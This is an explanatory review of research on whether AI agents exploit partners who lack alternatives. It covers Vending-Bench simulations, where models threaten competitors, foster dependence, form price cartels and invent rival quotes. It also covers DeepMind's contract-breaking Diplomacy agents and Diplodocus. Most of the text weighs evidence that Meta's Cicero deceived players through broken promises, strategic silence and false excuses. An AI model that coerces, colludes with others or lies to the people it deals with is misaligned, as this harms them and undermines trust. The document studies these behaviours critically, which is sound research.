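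The closest evidence comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation in which AI agents run vending machine businesses for a year. Its developer, the testing company Andon Labs, also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents operate machines at the same location and can email one another.

Some of the behaviour in these simulations looks like exploiting a partner with few alternatives. Futurism reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had sold stock at a considerable markup to competitors that desperately needed it. This could also be ordinary pricing, unless Opus would have charged less to a competitor that had plenty of stock or another supplier.

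Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports Andon Labs' finding that an earlier version of the model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supplies in order to dictate the competitor's prices. This is a clear example of cultivating dependence, because the agent created the relationship it later threatened to end. Neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor Claude Sonnet 4.6 did anything similar in the same simulation.

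Later models made similar moves. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 planned to lock a competitor into depending on it. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) described a simulation with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Opus 5 tried to become its rivals' wholesaler and put pressure on their prices. It finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

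In the simulations, models also lied about their own alternatives. Fable 5 told a supplier that a rival had quoted a lower price when none had. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also made up competitors' quotes. Like the invented rival bid for a house, these lies aren't evidence that the models target partners with few alternatives.

In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and found no instances of the deceptive and power-seeking conduct it had seen in them. Opus 4.8 also did worse at running the business. This is consistent with such conduct being profitable, but results from one model aren't enough to establish that.

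The arena's prompt encourages this kind of behaviour. It contains an instruction to maximise profits relative to competitors' and a warning that all but the most profitable agents will be shut down after a year. Harming a rival therefore counts as success, even if the agent earns nothing from it. By contrast, the buyers in the hold-up game made the same low offers without any instruction to maximise profit. A useful follow-up would test whether a vending agent still makes its rivals dependent when instructed only to run a good business.

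These are also individual episodes that the testers chose to report, with no count of how often agents had the opportunity and didn't take it. The system card doesn't specify whether the dependent competitor could have bought its stock elsewhere, which would determine how strong the threat was. Anthropic calls the assessment valuable because the company's own testing of long-running competition between agents is limited. It also says it could not give Andon Labs the final version of Mythos Preview, which it expects would behave somewhat better.

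Nobody seems to have run the sociologists' exchange-network experiments with language models either. In a related study, *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025), agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet trade resources. The study draws on the sociologist George Homans, who explained social behaviour as an exchange of rewards and costs. One ten-round experiment cost about $35, which the paper describes as an obstacle to running many.

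Bayati and colleagues note that players usually know only who their neighbours are and what a deal with each would be worth, so the human design would be easy to adapt. Researchers could put a language model in the middle of the three-trader line and limit it to one deal in some runs and two in others. If it demanded more when limited to one, it would probably be playing its neighbours off against each other.

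## Alliances and contracts among agents that do not use free language

When two parties negotiate, each can often work out its alternative before the talks begin, but with three or more, the alternative to one ally is usually another potential ally who is also negotiating. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two of them can form a government, so the small party has as many possible partners as the large ones and could demand far more than 2% of the budget.

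Suppose the two large parties, A and B, are negotiating. A's alternative is a deal with the small party, C, whose value to A depends on what C could get from B. If C expects B to offer it half the budget, A has to offer more than half, but if B would never govern with C, C will accept much less. A may have no say in whether B and C would work together. As with the three traders who could each make only one deal, the bidding may never settle.

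Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied alliances like these using agents that exchange offers in a fixed format. The agents cannot make a poor offer sound better or claim to have a rival offer that doesn't exist, but some can break their promises.

### Contracts over Diplomacy moves

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) started with agents that had learned to play no-press Diplomacy from human games and then through reinforcement learning. One of the agents' neural networks suggested plausible moves, and another estimated each player's chance of winning from a given position. The researchers froze both networks and added a hand-written negotiating procedure, so the agents did not learn how to negotiate.

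In one version, two players could agree to a turn of peace, staying out of each other's occupied provinces and supply centres. An agent offered peace if it expected a better chance of winning with the agreement than without it. It assumed that nobody else would make a deal, so it did not consider its partner's other possible allies.

In the other version, a contract fixed every move that both players would make on the next turn. An agent could propose one contract to each of the other players, but it could then choose only one of the contracts it had sent or received. Two players had a deal if they chose the same contract. Agents therefore had to compete for partners, and they picked their proposals in four steps:

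1. The agent sampled moves for itself and a possible partner, and paired the most promising ones to make candidate contracts.
2. It simulated the next turn under each contract, with sampled moves for the other five players, and estimated both sides' chances of winning.
3. It estimated both sides' chances without this contract.
4. It multiplied the two sides' gains over those no-deal chances, as in the Nash bargaining solution, and proposed the contract with the highest product.

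The no-deal chances are the hardest part to estimate because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, a player who turns down one contract may sign another with someone else. Their agents first assume that such a player ends up with no contract, then correct that assumption. They find the best deal for every pair of players, raise each player's no-deal chance to what it could get from its best deal with another partner, and repeat the process with the new figures. The agents change their estimates only part of the way each time, because otherwise the simulated players might keep switching partners. The traders in Bayati and colleagues' model revise their offers in much the same way.

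Suppose France is choosing a contract to offer Germany. France has a 20% chance of winning without a deal. Germany's chance is 10% if nobody else will deal with it, but 14% if it can sign with England.

| Contract | France's chance | Germany's chance | Score if Germany has no other ally | Score if Germany can sign with England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours France | 30% | 12% | 10 × 2 = 20 | 0, because Germany would do better with England |
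| Middle | 26% | 15% | 6 × 5 = 30 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| Favours Germany | 22% | 18% | 2 × 8 = 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

If Germany has no other ally, France proposes the middle contract. If Germany can turn to England, France proposes the one that favours Germany, which lowers France's chance of winning from 26% to 22%. France is therefore exploiting Germany's limited alternatives, but no agent learned to do this by playing. The behaviour follows from the Nash formula, which Kramár and colleagues chose because it leads to balanced deals that both sides are likely to accept.

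Agents that could make contracts on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not negotiate, and agents that could only agree on peace won up to 1.56 times as often. All of these agents chose their moves with the same networks, so the difference came from the contracts. The advantage grew as more of the seven players could negotiate, because each negotiator then had more possible allies. These win rates show that alliances help agents win, but they don't measure how much an agent gained from partners with few other options.

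### Breaking contracts

The agents described so far had to keep their contracts. Promises in real Diplomacy aren't binding, so Kramár and colleagues also built agents that could break them. The *Simple Deviator* signs contracts like any other agent and then moves as if it hadn't. The *Conditional Deviator* works out its best move assuming its partner will keep the contract, and breaks the contract whenever doing so gives it a better chance of winning. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

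The honest agents were easy to exploit because they would sign contracts with a player that had betrayed them the turn before. They trusted others as readily as the fixed partners did in the price-haggling experiments.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. *Binary Negotiators* refuse all further contracts with a player that has broken one with them. This leaves the deviator with fewer possible allies, and it greatly reduced the deviators' advantage. *Sanctioning Agents* go further and try to make the deviator lose. Instead of maximising its own chance of winning, *V*ᵢ, a Sanctioning Agent maximises

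*V*ᵢ − *αV*ⱼ

where *V*ⱼ is the deviator's chance and *α* sets how much the agent cares about revenge. The researchers set *α* to 1, so the agent would give up one percentage point of its own chance to take more than one from the deviator. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won less often than they did. In both cases only the betrayed player reacts, so a deviator can still sign contracts with everyone else.

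The Conditional Deviator does badly here partly because it breaks contracts for tiny gains and so makes enemies early. The researchers therefore built a *Learned Deviator*, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and its partners' ability to retaliate is weak enough. They tested many combinations of these two thresholds, each in more than 40,000 games against six Sanctioning Agents.

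| Best Learned Deviator | Peace contracts | Contracts over exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Advantage in win rate over Sanctioning Agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of first broken contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a broken contract | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after breaking a contract | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Breaking contracts doubled or tripled the win rate without sanctions but raised it by between 1% and 2% with them, and the best remaining strategy was to be honest almost all the time. The Learned Deviator won about half of the games in which it broke a contract, but the betrayal may not be why it won. It waits until its partners are weak, and by then it may already be ahead.

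Calling this agent "Learned" overstates how much it learned, because the researchers decided that it should weigh its gain against its partners' strength, and the search only set the two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues find it striking that human players, like the agent, tend to keep their promises until one crucial late betrayal. The agent's design made this kind of behavior likely, though the search could have set thresholds that led it to break contracts much more often.

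None of the deviators directly checks whether the partner it betrays could find another ally. The Learned Deviator looks for partners who can't retaliate, but a player may be too weak to retaliate even with several possible allies. Its behaviour is therefore evidence about choosing a safe moment for betrayal, and only indirect evidence about exploiting a partner's lack of alternatives.

The sanctions might not last if the agents could keep learning. Punishing a deviator also hurts the punisher, especially when there are many deviators, so agents might learn to stop punishing or to break contracts themselves. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, warn that this could gradually erode cooperation, and suggest that agents may need to meet again in later games or keep track of each other's reputations.

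### Why learners fail to form alliances without contracts

Kramár and colleagues gave their agents a ready-made way to form alliances. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) asked whether agents in a much simpler game, Gifting, would form alliances without one.

Three players start with five chips each in their own colour. On each turn a player must give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. When the original chips are gone, whoever has received the most wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first place share it. If everyone throws their chips away, all three tie at zero and get a third each. Two players who trade chips evenly can beat the third and get half each. But a player who accepts a chip and gives nothing back can win the whole prize.

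Hughes and colleagues call this an *alliance dilemma*, in which two players would both gain from working together, but each is tempted to cheat or afraid of being cheated. The problem also arises outside Gifting. They generated 1,000 random games with three players and two actions per player, and in 54% of them one player could put the other two in such a dilemma by sticking to a fixed way of playing.

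Three agents that each learned only from their own rewards soon stopped giving chips, and each ended up with a third of the prize. Early in training the other agents act almost at random, so a gift helps a rival and brings nothing in return. Once all three have learned to discard their chips, none of them can discover that gifts could be returned. When the researchers replaced one learner with a program that copied another learner's actions, the copied learner started giving chips and the pair shared the prize, so the learner could cooperate but needed a partner that already returned favours.

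Contracts solved the problem. On each turn, every agent could name a partner, an action for itself and an action for the partner. If two agents named the same contract, the game forced them to carry it out. When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, they learned to trade chips and consistently left the third with nothing. When all three could sign, they competed to be part of the winning pair.

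In another version, agents could also learn to use contracts that they were able to break. An agent had six turns to do what it had promised and lost 1 point, as much as the whole prize, if it failed. Agents didn't learn to use these contracts unaided, because they broke them by accident early in training and learned not to sign. The researchers had to push randomly chosen pairs into signing occasionally. The agents first learned to sign pointless contracts in which both sides threw chips away, and later learned to exchange gifts. They gave fewer chips than agents with binding contracts, probably because they still broke some promises.

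The designers supplied the contracts and their enforcement here, while the agents learned which ones to sign. The agent that couldn't sign contracts had no possible ally, and its share fell from a third to nothing. This shows how much an agent can lose by lacking alternatives, but the other two agents had no need of it and didn't press it for better terms.

### Do agents in stronger positions learn to take more?

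Bachrach and colleagues came closer to testing for exploitation. In their main game, five agents have different weights, and a team needs a combined weight of at least 15 to earn a reward. Each round, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a division of the reward. If everyone on the proposed team accepts, the game ends and the agents left out get nothing. If anyone refuses, there is a fixed probability that the game ends with no reward for anybody. Otherwise, another round begins.

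The researchers measured the strength of each agent's position by its *Shapley value*, which is the average contribution a player makes on joining a team, taken over every order in which the players could join one at a time. In a game like this one, where a team either succeeds or fails, that is the fraction of orders in which the player's arrival turns a failing team into a successful one. In the parliament with 49, 49 and 2 seats, the second party to join always completes the majority. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so all three have a Shapley value of one third.

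Shapley values can also be very unequal. If two agents have a weight of 4, three have a weight of 2, and a team needs 10, each heavy agent has a Shapley value of 30% and each light one 13.3%. Doubling an agent's weight therefore more than doubles its power in this example. Bachrach and colleagues calculated that fully rational players who knew there were exactly ten rounds would earn about 31.5% for each heavy agent and 12.4% for each light one.

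The agents learned simultaneously by playing 500,000 games against one another, with no human examples and no bargaining rule. The weights and the required total varied from game to game, and the agents could see both. Unlike the books-and-hats agents, they therefore had a reason to behave differently depending on who needed whom.

The agents learned to exploit partners with few alternatives. Agents in stronger positions earned more, and most agents' average earnings were close to their Shapley values. When positions were very unequal, stronger agents still earned more, but by less than the Shapley values predicted. The learning agents also earned slightly more than hand-written bots would have in their place. A bot that asked for a share in proportion to its weight averaged 17.8% of the reward, and one that used Shapley values averaged 18.5%.

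The agents' restraint in unequal games doesn't seem to come from misjudging their positions. A small network trained directly on the problem could predict Shapley values well, and telling the agents everyone's Shapley value left the pattern unchanged. Bachrach and colleagues suspect the cause is the learning process, in which each agent must adapt to others that keep changing. It may also be a mistake to expect an exact match with the Shapley value, which was designed as a fair division, because these agents were trying to earn as much as they could.

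This is the best evidence from agents without free language that training alone can teach agents to profit from a strong position. But average earnings depend on both how often an agent joins the winning team and how much of the reward it takes when it does. An agent could average 30% by joining 60% of the winning teams and taking half the reward each time, or by joining 80% of them and taking 37.5%. Only a larger share taken from the same partner would show that the agent was exploiting that partner's lack of options. The researchers could test this by comparing the offers a proposer makes to one partner as that partner's other possible teams change.

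In a second game, the agents had to walk across a grid to a coloured patch and form a team with whoever else was standing there. Each agent set the share it wanted, and a team formed once its members were heavy enough and their demands fitted within the reward. The researchers varied the heaviest agent's starting point, placing it up to ten squares from the nearest patch. When it started right beside a patch, it could begin bargaining early and ask for a lot. When it started further away, its weight was less of an advantage and its share fell significantly, because the others had time to form a team without it.

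### Diplodocus

An agent can also form alliances with no contracts or messages at all, as Meta's Diplodocus does in no-press Diplomacy. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained it by self-play but kept it close to human habits. In choosing its moves, the agent maximises

*u* − *λD*

where *u* is its expected score, *D* measures how far its choices depart from those of a model that imitates people, and *λ* sets how much that matters. In actual games Diplodocus assumes that other players stick to human habits to varying degrees, while using a small *λ* for itself.

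Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one agent and six people in each game. Nobody knew which player was the agent. The two versions averaged 27% and 26% of the available score, compared with the 14% that an average player would get. These were the best averages of anyone who played more than two games, though the margins of error are too wide to show that the agents were better than the best people. An earlier agent trained by self-play without any human data averaged 13%. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each picked a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to work with.

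In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, the expert Diplomacy player Markus Zijlstra describes a game he played as Austria, with Diplodocus as Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres, which players often treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support Austria's. These support orders had no tactical use, and Zijlstra read them as "I want to work with you". When he began to cooperate and left Austria slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

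This could be cultivating dependence, since a weakened Austria needs Italy's goodwill more. But Diplodocus looks only one turn ahead and uses a network to judge the resulting position, so it may not have planned the attack when it offered support. It could have learned friendly-looking support orders from human games, and attacked because Austria had left an opening. The account also has no information on whether Austria had another ally.

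In other games Diplodocus made itself dependent on a neighbor. As Germany, which people usually play with armies, it built mostly fleets and pushed into Scandinavia. Fleets are little use for defending Germany, so the plan relied on France not attacking from the west. According to Zijlstra, most French players left it alone because they didn't see a Germany full of fleets as a threat. Zijlstra now works harder for an early alliance with France but still won't play the full opening, because a hostile France could ruin an otherwise promising game.

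## Cicero's games against people

Unlike Diplodocus, which could signal only through its moves, Meta's other Diplomacy agent of 2022, Cicero, could also write to the other players in ordinary English and make promises it was free to break. Its makers tried to keep its messages honest, but critics who read the transcripts concluded that it had deceived people anyway. This dispute over lying has had much more attention than the separate question of whether Cicero took advantage of players who had nobody else to turn to.

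### From a plan to a message

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a system with two main parts, a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages. The language model was tiny by the standards of 2026, with 2.7 billion weights. The researchers trained it on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games that people had played on the website webDiplomacy. To write a message, Cicero went through roughly these steps:

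1. It predicted every other player's orders from the board and from its own conversation with that player. A model that imitates people supplied a first guess, and the planner shifted the guess towards orders that would benefit the player.
2. It chose its own orders for the turn as the best response to those predictions.
3. It chose the orders it would like the recipient to give. It considered only orders that the recipient might plausibly give, and picked the ones that were best for Cicero.
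4. The language model received both sets of orders, which the researchers call an *intent*, and wrote candidate messages to match.
5. Filters removed candidates that were nonsense, contradicted the intent or seemed likely to hurt Cicero's position.

Cicero planned again every time it sent or received a message. When the turn ended, it played its most recent plan.

In one of the paper's examples, Cicero's plans depended on England's reply to a peace offer. Cicero, playing France, was stuck in a fight with England and offered to call it off. If England agreed, Cicero expected England to retreat and planned to withdraw its own fleet. If England answered that it couldn't trust France, Cicero planned to attack Edinburgh. If England asked Cicero to pull its armies out of Kiel and Holland as well, Cicero planned to move the fleet but keep the armies in place, because leaving would have made it too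 vulnerable.

Like Diplodocus, Cicero looked only one turn ahead and used a network to evaluate the resulting position. The network's input included the board but none of the messages, so it could not distinguish a player who had just betrayed an ally from one in the same position who had kept every promise.

### What the honesty training covered

People lie in Diplomacy, so a model that simply imitated them would learn to write "I'm leaving Munich alone" while planning to attack Munich. To avoid this, the researchers used a second model to label each human message with the orders it implied, which weren't always the orders the player went on to give. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, they trained this second model only after removing the 5% of examples most likely to involve a lie. They found these by estimating how likely someone was to write something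 like "you lied to me last turn" on the following turn.

The language model thus learned to write messages that fitted the orders it was given, and in real games it was given Cicero's actual plan. Expert players judged 93% of its messages consistent with the plan before any filtering, compared with 83% for a version that saw the board but not the plan. Bakhtin and colleagues say that using the real plan maximised Cicero's honesty but risked telling a victim which territory Cicero was about to attack.

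The method ensured only that a message was honest when Cicero sent it, so Cicero could promise support, plan again a minute later and attack. Its earlier messages had a weak influence on its orders, because the planner slightly favored orders that fitted the conversation. Suppose the imitation model, given what Cicero had said, rated a betrayal as 100 times less likely than keeping the promise. By the paper's formula, Cicero would still betray its partner if this raised its expected share of the final score by more than about 1.4 percentage points, roughly a tenth of an average player's share.

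Cicero's promises about later turns were even less connected to its plans. To save time, it planned only the current turn, and the model that imitates people generated the later orders. When Cicero promised help for next year, it was therefore saying what a person in its position might say. An intent also contained only orders, so the method did not constrain claims about anything else, such as why Cicero had failed to reply.

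Cicero could also withhold information. One filter estimated how each candidate message would change the recipient's moves, and whether that would help or hurt Cicero. When the estimated effects differed enough, the filter dropped the worst three of eight candidates. An honest warning that Cicero was about to attack would tend to score badly, because the recipient could then defend against it. The researchers compare this to not revealing one's next move in rock-paper-scissors.

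### Forty anonymous games

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league between August and October 2022. It averaged 25.8% of the score, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game, and second among the 19 players with at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

The league's format made betrayal less risky than it would be among people who know each other. Players couldn't see one another's usernames during a game, so they could not easily recognize someone who had betrayed them in an earlier one. The games also stopped after eight game years, so breaking a promise at the very end could not lose a player an ally's future help. Bakhtin and colleagues didn't tell players until afterwards that one of them was a machine, because people in an earlier experiment had tried to identify the agent in order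 to attack it.

Talking seems to have helped Cicero coordinate. The supplement compares Cicero's final orders with those it had planned before anyone spoke. The final orders contained more successful support between Cicero and other players, though still less than between pairs of people. This doesn't show how many points Cicero gained by talking, because no silent version of it played in the league.

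### France's promise to England

Bakhtin and colleagues called Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to. VICE reported in *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero's creators had deliberately removed its ability to lie. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the transcripts and, in *AI Deception*, called Cicero "an expert liar". Their main example is from a game Cicero won as France, with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

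A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the order and some of the wording of Cicero's three key messages. Cicero first suggested to Germany that one of them move into the North Sea at England's expense, and Germany agreed to make the move. Cicero then offered England an alliance and promised to support it in the North Sea, and England gladly accepted. Finally, Cicero wrote to Germany, "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him."

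Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it had already planned the attack with Germany when it made the promise to England. Cicero's team, posting as MetaAI_Official in an online question-and-answer session in December 2022, had said that Cicero may change its mind about its moves and so not follow through, but that it doesn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

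Both sides can accept the opening message to Germany as honest. Cicero's plan at that point probably did call for Germany to be in the North Sea, since the language model based its messages on the orders planned for the recipient.

The readings diverge on the promise to England. It was a lie in the ordinary sense only if Cicero's plan at that moment contained no support for England. The language model would then have written a message that contradicted its instructions, and the filter for such contradictions would have missed it. This is quite possible. Experts found that about 7% of unfiltered messages didn't fit the plan, and the filter caught only 65% of such contradictions in a test. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in the league, so some contradictory ones must have got through. But a lie of this kind would be a malfunction of the language model, which is hard to reconcile with the word "premeditated".

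The promise could have been honest when Cicero sent it only if the plan changed twice, from attacking England to supporting it and back again. This explanation would be weak for a person, but Cicero planned again after every message, and England's reply alone would have set off a new round of planning. The order of the messages therefore doesn't rule out a change of plan, contrary to what Park and colleagues claim.

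The supplement suggests another possibility, which neither side seems to have raised. To keep up with five-minute turns, the researchers ran each of Cicero's conversations independently on a separate machine. The machine writing to England may have settled on a different plan from the one writing to Germany. Cicero would then have had two plans, and each message could have accurately described one of them.

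The last message looks the most damning because it treats England's false belief as an advantage. If the promise was a lie, Cicero was now benefiting from it. If the plan had changed, Cicero told Germany that England was still relying on the old promise, but didn't correct England. We can infer little about Cicero's planning from the wording, since the language model learned from the games of human players, who write such things to each other when they double-cross someone.

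Researchers could probably settle much of this with Cicero's code, which Meta released. They could rebuild the position, feed in the conversation up to the promise and see what Cicero planned to do, repeating the test many times because the planning involves random sampling. If Cicero almost never planned to support England, Park and colleagues would be right about the promise. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

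The dispute also depends on what counts as deception. Like the philosopher Brian Skyrms, Park and colleagues don't require an intention to lie. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Cicero could meet this definition even if every promise matched its plan at the time, provided it regularly left people relying on plans it had dropped. But showing that this was systematic requires knowing how often it happened, and Park and colleagues give examples without a rate. Their stronger claim, that Cicero made a commitment it "never intended to keep", is about its plans, and they had only its messages as evidence.

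The other examples are easier to explain. Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it attacked Russia after a non-aggression agreement. In both cases Cicero made the promise first, so it may have changed its plan afterwards. When Russia asked why it had attacked, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to attack first. This answer isn't good evidence of its reasons, because the language model was never given the planner's reasons for choosing an order, and the supplement lists explaining its actions among the model's weaknesses.

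In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and afterwards falsely told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. According to the supplement, the language model tended to make up details about its personal life because players often chat about theirs, and the researchers had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have made the player trust Cicero more, but there is no sign that the planner helped produce it.

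Some people thought the dispute was overblown. One commenter on *On the Diplomacy AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared Cicero's betrayals to a computer opponent in the strategy game *Civilization* that rolls a die and attacks despite a peace treaty. The comparison is fair when Cicero simply changed its plan, but it doesn't fit the filter that compared messages by their predicted effect on the recipient, because rolling a die doesn't involve predicting what the other player will do.

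### Silence and excuses

Markus Zijlstra, the expert who described his game against Diplodocus, also worked on Cicero. His account in the collection by Dharna and colleagues shows how Cicero could mislead people without breaking its rules. He says it generally didn't lie about its plans, but it stopped writing to players when it had decided to attack them or do something else they would dislike. It also sometimes went quiet when an ally rejected its plan and suggested a worse one.

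Zijlstra explains that Cicero drafted honest messages in these cases and that the strategic filter rejected them all. This differs slightly from the supplement, in which the filter drops three messages out of eight and so can't silence Cicero by itself. The other filters may have removed the rest. One of them, a nonsense filter, blocked about half of all messages in the league.

On the next turn, Cicero often apologised to a player it still planned to work with, writing that it had missed their message and would otherwise have given different orders. Zijlstra presumes that it learned this from people, who often give the same excuse after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well the first time. Players tended to treat the move as an honest mistake and carry on cooperating, while Cicero kept what it had gained.

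This is arguably a better example of deception than the promise to England, because the excuse was false whatever Cicero was planning. It was also believable in a game with five-minute turns. But Zijlstra is recalling what he saw and gives no counts. Researchers could count such excuses in the transcripts and check how often Cicero had received the message in time and what it gained from the excuse.

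### Playing against people who knew

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 new games to measure how well Cicero communicated. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. The games involved over 200 hours of human play in total. The players knew that at least one opponent was a machine. Before each round of talks, they entered the moves they were planning, and they marked every message they sent or received as true or false.

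Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if everyone had played equally well. The gap in territory between Cicero and people was large for some powers. Copies of Cicero playing Austria finished with 7.9 supply centres on average, compared with 1.0 for people, while for Italy there was hardly any difference.

To find broken promises, the researchers used a program that turned messages into proposed moves and compared these with the orders players gave. They counted persuasion as successful when a player dropped a planned move for one that another player had suggested.

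| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken promise | Attempts at persuasion that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero was less deceptive and less persuasive than people. Whether it was less deceptive depends on how one counts. Cicero sent about twice as many messages per game as a person did, so it had fewer broken promises per message. Per game, though, the program found almost as many broken promises for each copy of Cicero (about 1.3) as for each person (1.4). A fairer measure would be the share of promises that each side broke, but the paper doesn't report how many promises they made.

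In a sample the researchers checked, only 51% of the broken promises the program flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It also couldn't detect a broken alliance unless someone had named a specific move.

The players had the opposite impression. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, but only 7.1% of other people's. They weren't good judges, since they correctly spotted just five lies in messages between people. They also lied more to Cicero than to one another, in about 5.3% of messages compared with 2.0%.

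Distrust of machines could also explain part of Cicero's weakness at persuasion. By the end of a game, people could usually tell which players were machines, and they may have ignored advice they would have taken from a person. In Meta's league, where nobody knew Cicero was a machine, it may well have been more persuasive.

Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute Cicero's success to its tactics. They had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another, with three of the seven players able to send messages. The most helpful kind of communication added only 0.2 supply centres, which could be due to chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) quotes one of the researchers, Jonathan May, who calls what Cicero says over a game "garbage" that doesn't reflect what it is doing.

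However, these games are a poor guide to how much talking helps against people. In Meta's simulations, sending more messages to copies of Cicero made almost no difference, but agents that stayed silent did badly against models that imitate human players. Those models probably exaggerate the effect, because they had learned to cooperate with anyone who sent them many friendly messages. The effect against people may be somewhere in between. As for May's remark, Cicero's messages usually did match its plan for the current turn, but the problem was that the plan kept changing.

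### Detecting a deceptive proposal

A year later, many of the same researchers used part of Cicero to catch liars. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, took the network that judges positions and used it to check whether an offer was too good to be true. For each proposal, they calculated three numbers:

- The *bait* is how much the recipient would gain by accepting if the sender kept its word.
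- The *switch* is how much the recipient would lose if it accepted and the sender then betrayed it.
- The *edge* is how much the sender would gain from the recipient's cooperation while betraying it.

In one example, Austria asks Italy to help defend Serbia. If Austria is sincere, helping would raise Italy's expected share of the score by 5.4 percentage points compared with attacking Vienna. If Austria uses the opportunity to attack Trieste, Italy ends up 10.2 points worse off than if Austria had kept its word. In that case, Austria gains 1.1 points from Italy's help.

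A small classifier combined these numbers with the text of the message. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from games between people, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, but missed the other 61 lies. People who had received such messages caught a fifth of the lies, and only a quarter of the messages they suspected were lies. The method works best when a message proposes specific moves, and it is little help with vague assurances of friendship.

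The researchers also ran it on a much larger set of games that included some of Cicero's. It flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers agreed with 73% of the flags. The results don't separate Cicero's messages from people's, so they can't show how often Cicero made deceptive proposals.

### Did Cicero betray players who had no other ally?

No published study appears to have measured whether Cicero exploited players who had few alternatives. Park and colleagues, Zijlstra, and Wongkamjan and colleagues all describe broken promises or misleading messages, but none records whether the victim could have turned to someone else. For example, it is unclear whether England had another willing ally, such as Russia, when France betrayed it.

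Cicero's design gives some reason to expect that it would ask more of a player with few options. It chose its requests from the orders the recipient might plausibly give, picking the ones that were best for itself. Players with several good moves are unlikely to accept a request that would hurt their position, so Cicero would tend to rule such requests out. If all of the player's other moves lead to disaster, the same request becomes plausible and Cicero may make it. DeepMind's contract-making agents also adjusted their offers to a partner's other options because of a formula, not because they had learned to. Cicero was also limited to requests that people commonly make in the same situation.

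Cicero is less likely to have planned to isolate a player over several turns. It looked one turn ahead, and Bakhtin and colleagues say that it didn't model how its messages would affect relationships over a whole game. It could still have isolated players without planning to. If the network that scored positions gave high scores to boards where a neighbour was surrounded by enemies, Cicero would have favoured moves that led to those boards.

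Researchers could run a first test on the transcripts by using Cicero's own network to estimate how much each partner depended on Cicero. Suppose Austria can expect 12% of the score if it works with Cicero, 11% if it works with Italy instead, and 5% on its own. If Cicero refused to deal with it, Austria would lose only 1 percentage point if Italy were willing to help, but 7 if Italy were not. The switch score from the 2025 study is similar, but it measures how exposed Austria is once it has already trusted the other player.

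Researchers could then check whether Cicero broke more promises to the more dependent partners. They would have to compare cases in which Cicero stood to gain about as much and the victim was about as able to retaliate. Otherwise they might only find that Cicero attacked weak neighbours, as most good players do. There may also be too few cases, since in the 24 games from 2024 the program flagged 53 broken promises from Cicero to people, of which perhaps 27 were real.

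Replaying positions would give a clearer answer. Cicero never saw what other players wrote to each other, so it could learn about Austria's other options only from the board and from what people told it. Researchers could take one position and change a single message from Italy to Cicero. In one version, Italy would write that it had agreed to help Austria, and in the other, that it had turned Austria down but would leave it alone. The second message rules out an Italian attack because an attack would give Cicero a reason to join in regardless of Austria's alternatives. If Cicero demanded more from Austria or was more likely to break promises to it in the second version, Cicero would be exploiting Austria's lack of an ally. Researchers could use the same positions to test general-purpose language models, which also break promises in Diplomacy.

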